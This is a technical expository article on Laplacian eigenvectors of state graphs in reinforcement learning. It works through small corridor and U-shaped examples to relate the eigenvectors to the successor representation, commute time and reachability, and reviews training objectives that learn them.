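# Trained and emergent matches to Laplacian eigenvectors as evidence that an agent understands its environment

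## States as a graph and the eigenvectors of its Laplacian

Neural networks that learn to act in an environment, or to predict what happens in it, sometimes develop internal states that resemble the environment's Laplacian eigenvectors, patterns computed from which situations lead to which. Does such a network understand its environment, and does it matter whether someone trained it to match the eigenvectors?

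The eigenvectors come from graph theory. Their use with agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Some networks are trained on a spectral objective, a loss whose stated purpose is to recover these eigenvectors. A resemblance to the eigenvectors is called a trained match in these networks and an emergent match in networks trained on other objectives.

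### States, policies and the state graph

Reinforcement learning describes an environment as a set of states, such as the cells of a maze or the positions of a board game, together with the actions available in each. The agent picks an action and moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Together, a fixed policy and the environment determine the probability of going from state i to state j in one step. The transition matrix P collects these probabilities, one row per starting state, so every row sums to 1.

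The nodes of the state graph are the states, and its edges are the possible transitions between them. Each edge is weighted by how often the policy makes that transition. *The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) defines the graph this way for one fixed policy, so two agents with different policies in the same maze have different state graphs.

The Laplacian of the graph is L = D − A, where A is the symmetric matrix of edge weights and D is the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of A. If every edge has weight 1, the entry of D for a state is its number of edges. Given a function f that assigns a number f(i) to every state i, L replaces f(i) with the sum of the differences f(i) − f(j) over the neighbours j of i, each multiplied by the weight of the edge between i and j. An eigenvector of L is a function that L only rescales, so Lf = λf, where the number λ is the eigenvalue.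 Because L is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real and one can choose its eigenvectors to be perpendicular to each other. None of the eigenvalues is negative.

### Why small eigenvalues go with smooth eigenvectors

The Dirichlet energy of a function f on the graph is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times the squared difference between f's values at the two endpoints. This sum equals fᵀLf, because an edge of weight w between u and v contributes w·f(u)² and w·f(v)² through the diagonal of L and −2w·f(u)f(v) through the off-diagonal entries, which add up to w(f(u) − f(v))². If f is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, then fᵀLf = λfᵀf = λ, so its energy equals its eigenvalue. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue is therefore "smooth", meaning that it assigns nearly equal values to neighbouring states.

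The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector is constant, with no differences to add up. This eigenvector carries no information about any state, and *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) discards it, as is usual. The next eigenvector has the lowest energy of all unit-length functions perpendicular to the constant one. Its values must sum to zero, so it has to change sign somewhere, and a large change adds the least energy where few edges cross. *Proto-value Functions* (Mahadevan and Maggioni, 2007) computed the eigenvectors for a grid of two rooms joined by one doorway, with 57 accessible cells. The second was negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other. Later eigenvectors must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which forces them to vary over shorter stretches of the graph, until the last ones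 separate neighbouring states rather than whole regions. The eigenvectors reflect doorways and walls because they depend on which moves are possible. This dependence also links them to commute time, the expected number of steps a random walk takes to go from one state to another and back.

The activity of each unit in a network is a function on the states, and the Dirichlet energy of the whole representation is the sum of the energies of its units. Minimising this energy alone is not useful, because a network that responds identically to every state has zero energy. If the units must also be perpendicular and of unit length, the lowest energy that d units can reach is the sum of the d smallest eigenvalues, as Wu and colleagues point out.

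### A corridor of four cells

The smallest useful example is a corridor of four cells in a row. The agent moves left or right with equal probability, and if it bumps into an end wall it stays where it is. The graph has three edges, each of weight 1, and the Laplacian has the rows

(1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, −1), (0, 0, −1, 1).

From an end cell the agent stays put half the time and steps inward half the time; from a middle cell it goes each way half the time. The transition matrix therefore has the rows

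(½, ½, 0, 0), (½, 0, ½, 0), (0, ½, 0, ½), (0, 0, ½, ½),

which is exactly P = I − L/2, where I is the identity matrix. (Many papers weight edges by transition probability and write L = I − P when P is symmetric. Here that gives half of the L above, with the same eigenvectors and halved eigenvalues.)

The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The first non-constant eigenvector, (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653), decreases from one end of the corridor to the other. Its energy is the sum of the squared differences between neighboring states, 0.382² + 0.542² + 0.382² = 0.586, which matches its eigenvalue. The next eigenvector, (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), is positive at the two ends and negative in the middle. The last, (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271), changes sign at every step.

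### The successor representation has the same eigenvectors

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed that an agent should treat two states as similar when the states that follow them are similar. The matrix he introduced for this purpose, the successor representation, gives for each starting state the expected number of visits to every other state, with a visit t steps ahead counting for γᵗ. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Since the t-th power of P holds the probabilities of where the agent will be after t steps, the matrix is

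M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹.

With γ = 0.9, the row for an agent that starts in cell 1 of the corridor is (3.97, 2.63, 1.87, 1.53). The start counts as a visit, and the row sums to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

In the corridor, M has the same eigenvectors as L, even though its definition doesn't use L. If Lf = λf, then Pf = μf with μ = 1 − λ/2, because P = I − L/2. Each further application of P multiplies by μ again, so Pᵗf = μᵗf, and summing the series that defines M gives Mf = f/(1 − γμ).

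| Eigenvector (cells 1 to 4) | Eigenvalue of L | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of M, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653) | 0.586 | 0.707 | 2.75 |
| (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271) | 3.414 | −0.707 | 0.61 |

The smoothest eigenvectors have the smallest eigenvalues in L but the largest in M, so they dominate any compressed version of the successor representation. This matters for emergent matches because a network trained only to predict where an agent will go may learn features close to the Laplacian eigenvectors, even though its loss includes no graph. The reversal also has a practical benefit. In *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) note that estimates of the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors are more robust to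 noise, and they learn M to extract its eigenvectors.

### Proto-value functions

The eigenvectors were first used in reinforcement learning to approximate value functions. A value function gives the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect from each state onward. Designers used to build approximations from hand-picked functions, such as polynomials of the state's coordinates. These do badly near walls, where two cells can be close in space but have very different values. Mahadevan (2005), in *Proto-Value Functions*, proposed using the smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors instead. He named them proto-value functions because he regarded them as the building blocks of every value function on a given graph. In a three-room grid of 1,260 states, ten of them gave a recognisable approximation of the optimal value function. He also computed them for chains of 50 states, which are longer versions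 of the corridor. In the paper's full method, the agent explores, builds the graph from the transitions it has seen, and then learns a policy using the eigenvectors. Mahadevan and Maggioni later extended the method to large and continuous state spaces.

The table shows why this works. The value function is V = Mr, where r lists the expected reward in each state. M multiplies each component of r along the eigenvectors by the number in the last column, so the smooth components grow the most. With a reward of 1 in cell 4 of the corridor and none elsewhere, the values are (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97), and the first two eigenvectors alone give (1.33, 2.01, 2.99, 3.67).

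The construction does not work for every reward. If the rewards follow the pattern (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), the first two eigenvectors capture none of the value function. Mahadevan and Maggioni acknowledge a case of this kind, which they consider somewhat pathological, and treat how often it occurs in natural tasks as an empirical question. More important for the question of understanding, the construction uses no rewards. A match to these eigenvectors is therefore evidence about what a network has learned of the connections between states, but not about whether it has learned which states are worth reaching.

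### When the eigenvectors stop agreeing

M is a sum of powers of P, so it shares eigenvectors with P under any policy. P is less certain to share eigenvectors with L, and the corridor example made that match look more reliable than it is.

One difficulty is normalisation. Besides D − A there is the normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2)(D − A)D^(−1/2), which corrects for the fact that some states have more edges than others. Machado and colleagues prove that, for a uniform random policy, its eigenvectors are those of M with each entry multiplied by the square root of that state's entry in D (and by a constant, which changes nothing). They add that the directions agree when every state has the same number of actions. In the corridor every cell has two, provided one counts a bump as an edge from the end cell to itself. Remove the bumps, so that an agent at the end always steps back inward, and three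 versions of the first non-constant eigenvector come apart:

- D − A still gives (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653).
- P and M give (0.632, 0.316, −0.316, −0.632).
- The normalised Laplacian gives (0.577, 0.408, −0.408, −0.577).

These are close, and all of them decrease. They can differ much more on a graph where some states have many more edges than others, so a researcher who reports a match has to say which version the network matched.

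Policies that prefer one direction cause more trouble. Suppose we restore the bumps in the corridor and the agent goes right three times out of four. P is no longer symmetric, and its first non-constant eigenvector becomes (0.895, 0.432, 0.055, −0.099). The walls have not moved, but the agent now spends most of its time at the right-hand end, and the eigenvector has changed a great deal. P can also have complex eigenvalues and eigenvectors, as it does for an agent that only steps clockwise around a ring of three states. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, give this as their reason for symmetrising P before they compute a basis from it.

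Symmetrising needs some care. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the Laplacian of a general policy as

L = I − ½(P + Φ⁻¹PᵀΦ),

where Φ is the diagonal matrix of the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state. The tempting shortcut is to average P with its transpose Pᵀ and leave Φ out. In the biased corridor the shortcut produces a matrix whose first row sums to 0.75 and whose last row sums to 1.25, and the constant function is no longer an eigenvector. Giorgi and colleagues found expressions in two published papers that hold only under strong assumptions about P, though they judge that the main results of both papers survive. Even the correct formula has a cost, since it averages the walk with its own time reversal and so discards the direction of travel. A network could match the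 resulting eigenvectors very well and hold no information about which doors open only one way.

### What counts as a match

A claim that a network matches the eigenvectors can mean that single units, or single directions in its activity, line up with single eigenvectors. It can also mean only that the network's activity spans the same subspace, so that some linear recombination of its units gives the eigenvectors. The second meaning is needed because the graph does not determine the eigenvectors uniquely. If f is an eigenvector then so is −f, and nothing about the environment determines which sign to use. Symmetry can add further ambiguity. If the ends of the corridor are joined to make a ring of four cells, the eigenvalue 2 occurs twice. One valid pair of eigenvectors for it is (0.707, 0, −0.707, 0) and (0, 0.707, 0, −0.707), and another is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5).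 Training can also add ambiguity, because any rotation of the smoothest d eigenvectors among themselves has the same total Dirichlet energy. Wu and colleagues therefore score their learned representations by subspace. A subspace match is the fairer test where such rotations are arbitrary, but it is also easier to pass. Four units with linearly independent activity across the four cells of the corridor span every possible function on it, including the eigenvectors, whatever the network has learned. The comparison is therefore informative only when the subspace has far fewer dimensions than the environment has states.

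## Why these eigenvectors describe reachability and not distance in space

A straight corridor of six cells can be bent into a U, with cells 1, 2 and 3 running down the left arm and cells 4, 5 and 6 running back up the right arm. The two end cells then lie side by side with a wall between them. The agent moves by the same rules as in the corridor of four cells, bumps included, and bending the corridor changes none of its moves. The straight corridor and the U therefore have the same state graph, Laplacian and eigenvectors, although the end cells are five cell-widths apart in the straight corridor and one cell-width apart in the U. The first non-constant eigenvector is (0.558, 0.408, 0.149, −0.149, −0.408, −0.558) in both. Its values differ most between the two end cells, even though these are neighbours in space in the U.

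The same reasoning applies to any environment, because L depends only on which moves occur and how often, not on coordinates, lengths or angles. Suppose the states of two environments can be matched one to one so that corresponding moves have equal weights. The two Laplacians are then the same matrix with its rows and columns in a different order, so reordering the entries of an eigenvector of one gives an eigenvector of the other with the same eigenvalue. This holds even if one environment has cells a centimetre wide and the other has cells a kilometre wide, or if one is a board game, whose positions have no physical distance between them.

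Changing the moves without changing any length does alter the eigenvectors. Removing the wall between the end cells of the U lets the outward move from one end lead to the other. This turns the corridor into a ring and raises the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of L from 0.268 to 1. Giorgi and colleagues instead added walls to a 15 × 15 grid, blocking up to 50 of the passages between neighbouring cells while keeping a route between any two cells. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue fell as they added walls.

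A match to the eigenvectors is therefore evidence about lengths only where lengths happen to govern the moves.

### Diffusion distance and commute time

The simplest measure of reachability is the number of moves on the shortest path. Diffusion distance and commute time are based on a random walk, and both can be calculated exactly from the eigenvectors and their eigenvalues. Let v₁, v₂, … be the unit eigenvectors of L, ordered from smoothest to roughest, with v₁ constant. Each vᵢ has eigenvalue λᵢ for L and μᵢ for the transition matrix P.

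Diffusion distance compares two walkers, one starting at x and one at y, by where each is likely to be after t steps. If pₜ(x, z) is the probability of going from x to z in t steps and P is symmetric, the squared diffusion distance is

δₜ(x, y)² = Σ_z (pₜ(x, z) − pₜ(y, z))² = Σᵢ μᵢ²ᵗ (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y))².

The second equality holds because row x of Pᵗ is the sum of the terms μᵢᵗvᵢ(x)vᵢ, and the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1. As t grows, the powers of μᵢ shrink and the smoothest eigenvectors dominate. In the U, the agent rests on half of its steps, because an agent that never rests can alternate between odd and even cells, and the diffusion distance would then partly measure that alternation. After ten steps, the diffusion distance between the end cells is 0.558 with the wall and 0.033 without it. Cells 3 and 4, which are adjacent at the bottom of the U, are 0.149 apart with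 the wall.

*Place Cells as Proximity-Preserving Embeddings* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses closely related coordinates to model place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Each eigenvector is multiplied by a power of its eigenvalue, so that the inner product of two states' coordinates equals the probability that a random walk goes from one to the other in t steps. The researchers fitted a normalised, non-negative version of these coordinates on a 40 × 40 lattice. A simulated agent then used them to navigate, always stepping to the nearby position with the strongest link to the goal. It reached the goal in all 50 trials in each of four environments. In a U-shaped maze, its paths were about as efficient as those of a wall-following algorithm that knew the shorter way round each obstacle, and in a four-room maze they were usually shorter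 than the algorithm's. Closeness under a random walk is therefore enough to navigate by, at least when the whole transition matrix is available for the fit.

Commute time is the expected length of a round trip. Its formula is

C(x, y) = vol(G) × Σᵢ (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y))² / λᵢ, summing from i = 2,

where vol(G), the volume of the graph, is the total number of edge-ends, or the total weight if edges have weights. In the U every cell has two moves, counting a bump as an edge from the cell to itself, so the volume is 12 with or without the wall. The two measures differ only in how they weight the eigenvectors. Replace μᵢ²ᵗ in the diffusion distance by the sum of μᵢᵏ over every k from 0 upwards and the weight becomes 1/(1 − μᵢ), which in the walled U is 2/λᵢ. Diffusion distance looks at one duration, and commute time adds up all of them.

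The sum in the formula is also an electrical resistance, which makes small cases easy to work out by hand. Von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, explain that if every edge is a one-ohm resistor, the commute time between two states is the volume times the effective resistance between them. Resistances in series add, and for two resistances in parallel 1/R = 1/R₁ + 1/R₂.

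With the wall in place, five edges in series connect the end cells of the U, so the resistance between them is 5 and their commute time is 12 × 5 = 60 steps. Removing the wall adds one edge in parallel with those five, which lowers the resistance to 5/6 and the commute time to 12 × 5/6 = 10 steps, although the cells have not moved.

Commute time also differs from shortest-path length. Cells 1 and 4 are three steps apart by the shortest path whether or not the wall is there. With the wall, their commute time is 12 × 3 = 36. Without it, a second route of three edges opens up, the resistance halves to 1.5, and the commute time falls to 18. A random walker benefits from every extra route, even one that is no shorter than the existing route. Commute time also adds together two directions that can differ. With the wall, the walker needs 12 steps on average to get from cell 1 to cell 4 and 24 to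 get back, because on the return it can wander off towards cell 6.

### Plain distance between coordinates does not track reachability

*Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) showed that the straight-line distance between two states in eigenvector coordinates does not, in general, measure how hard one state is to reach from the other. These coordinates are a state's values on the first few eigenvectors, and the distance between them is commonly used for this purpose. In several of the paper's mazes, one state was clearly closer to the goal than another but farther from it in eigenvector coordinates.

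In the extreme case, where every eigenvector is kept, all pairs of different states are equally far apart, so plain distance shows only whether two states are different. The unit eigenvectors, placed side by side, form the columns of a square matrix. These columns are perpendicular and of length 1, so the matrix is orthogonal, and its rows are also perpendicular and of length 1. Each row holds the coordinates of one state, so the squared distance between any two states is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the distance is √2. Discarding the constant eigenvector doesn't change these distances, since all states have the same value on it.

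With the wall in place, the table shows how much each eigenvector contributes to the squared distance between the two end cells of the U and between the adjacent cells 3 and 4.

| Eigenvalue of L | Ends: squared difference | Ends: divided by eigenvalue | Cells 3 and 4: squared difference | Cells 3 and 4: divided by eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.268 | 1.244 | 4.643 | 0.089 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
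| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.732 | 0.089 | 0.024 | 1.244 | 0.333 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Both pairs have the same total, but the ends differ mostly on the smoothest eigenvector and the adjacent cells differ mostly on the roughest. Dividing by the eigenvalue gives more weight to differences on the smoother eigenvectors, and the totals become the correct resistances, 5 for the ends and 1 for the adjacent cells.

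That division is the correction which Wang and colleagues propose. They divide each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that a state s has the coordinates v₂(s)/√λ₂, v₃(s)/√λ₃ and so on. The squared distance between two states is then the sum in the commute-time formula, and the distance itself is proportional to the square root of the commute time. They also show that these coordinates are, up to a constant factor, what classical multidimensional scaling returns when given the commute times. (Multidimensional scaling is a standard method for placing items in space so that their distances reproduce a given table of dissimilarities.)

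In practice, people keep only a few of the eigenvectors. The distances from cell 1 of the walled U shown below use only the two smoothest non-constant ones.

| Cell | True commute time | Plain distance | Commute time estimated after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.522 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.080 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 36 | 1.225 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 48 | 1.088 | 44.8 |
| 6 | 60 | 1.115 | 55.7 |

By plain distance, cell 4 is farther from cell 1 than cell 6 is. The rescaled estimates are too low, especially for the nearest cell, but they put the cells in the right order. Wang and colleagues bound the error from the missing eigenvectors by a constant times the sum of their 1/λᵢ values. They argue that this error stays modest because the missing eigenvalues are the largest. The √2 result gives a simpler bound. The squared differences on the missing eigenvectors add up to at most 2, so the error is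 at most twice the volume divided by the smallest missing eigenvalue. In this example the bound is 12 steps, and the largest error in the table is 8.

Their experiments tested whether the correction matters to a learning agent. They used two gridworlds with 391 and 611 states, and two continuous mazes in which a ball moves a small fixed step in any direction. In each, they collected transitions with a uniformly random policy from random starting points and trained a network to output ten-dimensional eigenvector coordinates. They estimated each eigenvalue as the average squared change in the matching output over one transition, which works because an eigenvector's Dirichlet energy equals its eigenvalue. Along sample routes to a goal, the rescaled distance fell steadily, while the plain distance rose in some stretches even though the agent was getting closer.

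They then used the distances for reward shaping, which gives an agent extra reward for progress so that it does not have to find the goal by luck. Half of the reward was −1 for every step until the goal, and the other half was minus the distance to the goal. In the U, an agent in cell 5 that is heading for cell 1 should step to cell 4, but plain distance on two eigenvectors would penalise that step. Averaged over several goals with 10 runs each, agents with the rescaled distance needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the same performance as agents with the plain distance. Replacing the learned eigenvectors with exact ones made little difference to either method, so poor training of the network does not explain the gap. Performance improved as the number of dimensions rose from 2 and levelled off by 10.

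Wang and colleagues also shaped the reward with the straight-line distance to the goal in the maze, and the rescaled eigenvector distance beat this baseline by a large margin too. The network received only metric information in these runs, the agent's (x, y) position. Its outputs followed reachability because of the objective and the transitions it was trained on. Runs with top-view images as input gave similar results.

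### When geometry comes back

In some environments, which are common in experiments, the eigenvectors do reflect ordinary geometry. Suppose an agent on a large grid steps to each of its four neighbours with probability ¼. In one step, the probability of being in a given cell changes by ¼ × (the sum of its neighbours' probabilities − 4 × its own), and the expression in brackets is −L applied to the probabilities. If the cells shrink, and the time per step shrinks with the square of their width, this rule becomes the heat equation, as Zhao and colleagues derive in detail. In that limit −L, suitably scaled, becomes the Laplace operator, the sum of the second derivatives in each direction. On a curved surface, the corresponding operator is the Laplace–Beltrami operator. Von Luxburg and colleagues cite proofs that the Laplacians of graphs linking nearby random sample points converge to it.

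The eigenvectors then become the standing waves of the space. In a rectangular room they are products of cosines along the two sides, and the smoothest non-constant one varies along the longer side. The eigenvectors reflect lengths here because every step covers the same distance, so counting steps measures distance. This holds only under fairly strict conditions. Steps must be equally long everywhere. For example, if mud in half of a corridor halves the length of the agent's steps there, that half takes up two-thirds of the state graph. Sampling must also be even, since otherwise the weights reflect where the agent spends its time as well as the shape of the space. Finally, the region must be open for the result to resemble straight-line distance. If the agent stays in place when it bumps into a wall, then in the limit no heat crosses that wall and heat has to go around it.

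Heat flow also gives a direct formula for distance. At short times t, the heat that reaches y from x is roughly

(1/4παt) × exp(−d(x, y)²/4αt),

where α is the rate of diffusion (¼ for this grid) and d is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route inside the permitted region. Zhao and colleagues take this from a theorem of Varadhan and its extensions to regions with walls. In an open field d is the straight-line distance. Between the ends of the U, d still goes the long way round, so even here the recovered length is that of a possible journey.

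The formula requires short times, when the rough eigenvectors still carry nearly full weight. At long times only the smoothest ones remain, and these are also the ones that researchers usually compare with a network. Zhao and colleagues likewise associate short times with geodesic distance and long times with connectivity. They also claim that stretching a corridor leaves the smooth eigenvectors unchanged, because these depend on adjacency, not precise distances. That is true if the cells stretch along with the corridor. If the cells keep their size, a longer corridor contains more of them, which changes the state graph. For example, doubling the U to twelve cells raises the commute time between its ends from 60 to 24 × 11 = 264.

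Open rooms and straight corridors are poor places to test whether a match reflects reachability or distance in space. In the straight corridor of six cells, position in metres has a correlation of 0.995 with the first non-constant eigenvector. A network that had learned only coordinates would match that eigenvector almost perfectly, and so would one that had learned only connections. Distinguishing them requires an environment where some places are close in space but many steps apart, or an experiment that changes the walls without changing the lengths.

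### Limits of the reachability reading

"Reachability" here means reachability under the policy that generated the transitions. If the wall in the U is removed but the agent never steps through the gap, its state graph has no edge there and its eigenvectors are still those of the walled U. If it crosses the gap on one in twenty of its steps from an end cell and stays put on nine in twenty, the new edge has a weight of 0.1 and the commute time between the ends is 40, between the 60 of the walled U and the 10 of the ring. A match to these eigenvectors therefore reflects both the agent's habits and the layout. Wang and colleagues checked a related weakness by starting more and more of their data-collecting episodes in dead-end rooms. The rescaled distances held up under moderate skew and failed only when so much of the maze went unvisited that the graph split into disconnected pieces. This result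 is reassuring about uneven sampling but is little evidence about policies with strong preferences, since the agent still chose its moves at random.

One-way moves are a more basic obstacle, because all the distances above are the same in both directions. If an agent on a ring of six cells can only step clockwise, it takes one step to reach the next cell and five to get back, and the round trip between any two cells is six steps. The symmetrised Laplacian of this ring is the Laplacian of an agent that steps either way with equal probability, so its eigenvectors give commute times of 10 steps for neighbouring cells and 18 for opposite cells, instead of six for both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reversible actions. They note that most Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, contain irreversible transitions, and that extending the method to directed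 graphs is hard.

Commute time can also lose information about a graph's structure as the graph grows. Von Luxburg and colleagues proved that in many large graphs the commute time between nodes u and v, divided by the graph's volume, tends to 1/d_u + 1/d_v, where d_u and d_v are the numbers of edges at the two nodes. This limit does not depend on the rest of the graph, and it makes the node with the most edges the nearest neighbour of every other node. The result covers graphs that link each random sample point to its nearest neighbours or to all points within some radius, and several kinds of random graph, including some with two clearly separated clusters. In simulations, about 1,000 nodes were often enough to bring the commute time very close to the limit, and the effect was stronger for data of higher dimension.

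In electrical terms, current can leave u through only d_u edges, but after that so many routes lead towards v that the middle of the graph adds almost no resistance. Similarly, a random walk takes so long to reach v that its starting point no longer matters.

The proof requires that the graph have no severe bottleneck and that the smallest number of edges at any node grow with the size of the graph. Grid mazes fail the second condition, since a cell has at most four neighbours in a maze of any size, and many also fail the first. In the U, the limiting expression would give 12 steps for every pair of cells, but the true figure for the two ends is 60. The commute times in Wang and colleagues' gridworlds are therefore not obviously at risk of approaching the limiting expression. The risk is greater for an agent with rich observations, such as camera images or readings from many sensors, if a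 researcher builds its state graph by linking each observation to many similar ones.

Even then, the smooth eigenvectors remain informative. Von Luxburg and colleagues stress that the Laplacian still converges to a meaningful limit under similar assumptions. The √2 result helps explain how the smooth eigenvectors can stay informative when the commute time does not. Any two states differ by a total of 2 in squared coordinates, and in a large, densely linked graph nearly all of that difference comes from the many rough eigenvectors. If every node has about d edges, most of those eigenvalues are close to d, so the sum in the commute-time formula comes to roughly 2/d, which is 1/d_u + 1/d_v. The sum still includes the few smooth terms that describe the layout, but the rough terms far outweigh them. Keeping only the ten or so smoothest eigenvectors, rescaled, removes most of the rough terms. The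 resulting distance no longer approximates the commute time, but it may well describe the layout better.

There is little evidence yet on how such distances perform on data of this kind. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared distance in Laplacian coordinates with ordinary distance between readings. They used each to find similar moments in a week of readings from a water treatment plant, with 142 features per moment. Models built on the Laplacian distance followed the recorded membrane pressure more closely over long simulations. For water temperature and turbidity, ordinary distance better predicted which learning rates would work. They suggest this may be because they had tuned the Laplacian coordinates on the pressure sensor.

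## Representations trained to match the eigenvectors

Computing the eigenvectors exactly requires writing out and decomposing the whole transition matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. This is easy for a corridor but impractical for a robot with a camera. Researchers therefore train a network that takes one state as input and outputs d numbers, one for each of the d smoothest eigenvectors. They train it on a spectral objective, so any resemblance between its outputs and the eigenvectors is a trained match.

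### The graph drawing loss

The method of Wu and colleagues needs only a store of transitions collected under one fixed policy. Write f₁(s), …, f_d(s) for the network's outputs at state s. The main part of the loss is

G = ½ E[ Σₖ (fₖ(s) − fₖ(s′))² ],

where E is the average over sampled transitions from a state s to the next state s′. This is the Dirichlet energy of the outputs, estimated from samples, and lowering it pulls the outputs for successive states together. It is known as the graph drawing objective because it comes from a method for drawing graphs with linked nodes close together.

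To rule out constant outputs, the loss also has a part that keeps the outputs orthonormal. Averaged over states, the product fⱼfₖ should be 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues penalise the squared error of this average. A single sampled state gives a biased estimate of a squared average, so they draw two states u and w independently and multiply their errors:

b E[ Σⱼₖ (fⱼ(u)fₖ(u) − δⱼₖ)(fⱼ(w)fₖ(w) − δⱼₖ) ].

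Here δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise, and b sets the strength of the penalty. If φ(s) is the vector of all d outputs, the sum equals (φ(u)·φ(w))² − |φ(u)|² − |φ(w)|² + d. Lowering this sum pushes the vectors of unrelated states towards right angles with each other and stops them from shrinking to zero. Each training step samples a batch of transitions and independent states, computes both parts of the loss and adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent.

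Wu and colleagues tested the method on a four-room gridworld with 152 states and a uniformly random policy. They made the learned outputs exactly orthonormal, then measured how far the outputs' energy was above the minimum possible. The gap was smaller than for two older methods that decompose a matrix built from the data, whether the input was a state's index, its coordinates or an image.

### Unequal weights remove the rotations

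An energy score of this kind cannot detect a rotation. In the corridor of four cells with d = 2, the lowest possible energy is 0.586, which the constant eigenvector and the first non-constant one reach together. The following pair of functions also reaches it:

(0.815, 0.545, 0.162, −0.108) and (−0.108, 0.162, 0.545, 0.815).

These two vectors are the sum and difference of the two eigenvectors, each divided by √2. Each has an energy of 0.293, and neither is an eigenvector. The graph drawing objective has the same value for both pairs, so minimizing it by gradient descent doesn't favor either one.

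Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, a paper that predates their work on rescaling for reachability, solved this by giving the outputs unequal weights. With uᵢ as the vector of the i-th output over all states, the generalised loss is

Σᵢ cᵢ uᵢᵀLuᵢ, with c₁ > c₂ > … > c_d > 0,

under the same orthonormality condition. The largest weight falls on the first output, so the cheapest arrangement puts the smoothest function there. With weights 2 and 1 in the corridor, the eigenvectors in the right order cost 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.586 = 0.586. The rotated pair costs 2 × 0.293 + 1 × 0.293 = 0.879, and the eigenvectors in the wrong order cost 1.172. Wang and colleagues prove that the ordered eigenvectors are the only minimum, up to sign, provided that the d smallest eigenvalues all differ and that the outputs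 stay within the span of the d smoothest eigenvectors. They checked both conditions in two gridworlds and found that they held.

They then trained networks with ten outputs on both losses. They compared each output with the corresponding exact eigenvector by absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives averages over the ten outputs and three runs. In the two continuous environments, the "exact" eigenvectors are numerical approximations.

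| Environment and input | Graph drawing | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| GridRoom, coordinates | 0.239 | 0.991 |
| GridMaze, coordinates | 0.220 | 0.962 |
| GridRoom, image | 0.310 | 0.985 |
| GridMaze, image | 0.229 | 0.984 |
| PointRoom (continuous), coordinates | 0.239 | 0.963 |
| PointMaze (continuous), coordinates | 0.255 | 0.779 |

A network that found exactly the right ten-dimensional subspace but rotated it at random would score about 0.26 on average, and the low scores in the middle column are close to that. Both losses may therefore have recovered much the same information about the maze, with only the second arranging it one eigenvector per output.

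### Recovering the eigenvalues as well

Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, found two remaining problems. The first is that both earlier losses enforce orthonormality only through a penalty, and a penalty of finite strength b shifts the solution. For example, a single output that follows an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ minimises λ|u|² + b(|u|² − 1)², so its squared length settles at 1 − λ/(2b) rather than 1. With several outputs, the shift can allow them to be rotations of the eigenvectors again, despite the unequal weights. The second is that the best value of b differs between environments. Researchers had chosen b by comparing the outputs with the true eigenvectors, which is impossible where those are unknown.

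Their augmented Lagrangian objective is

max over β, min over u: Σᵢ uᵢᵀLuᵢ + Σⱼ Σₖ≤ⱼ βⱼₖ(uⱼᵀ[uₖ] − δⱼₖ) + b Σⱼ Σₖ≤ⱼ (uⱼᵀ[uₖ] − δⱼₖ)².

The square brackets mark a stop-gradient, so the optimiser treats whatever is inside them as a constant. Training therefore makes the second output perpendicular to the first without adjusting the first in return. The first output converges to the smoothest function, the second to the smoothest function perpendicular to the first, and so on, so the weights cᵢ are no longer needed.

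The numbers βⱼₖ are multipliers, one per constraint, which training adjusts as long as the constraint is violated. Once every constraint holds, the penalty has no effect on the outputs, and an output stops changing only if 2Luᵢ + βᵢᵢuᵢ = 0. Then uᵢ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −βᵢᵢ/2. The smoothing term shrinks rougher outputs more strongly, and the multiplier measures the push needed to keep an output at unit length. For the first non-constant eigenvector of the corridor, β would settle at −1.172, which gives the eigenvalue 0.586.

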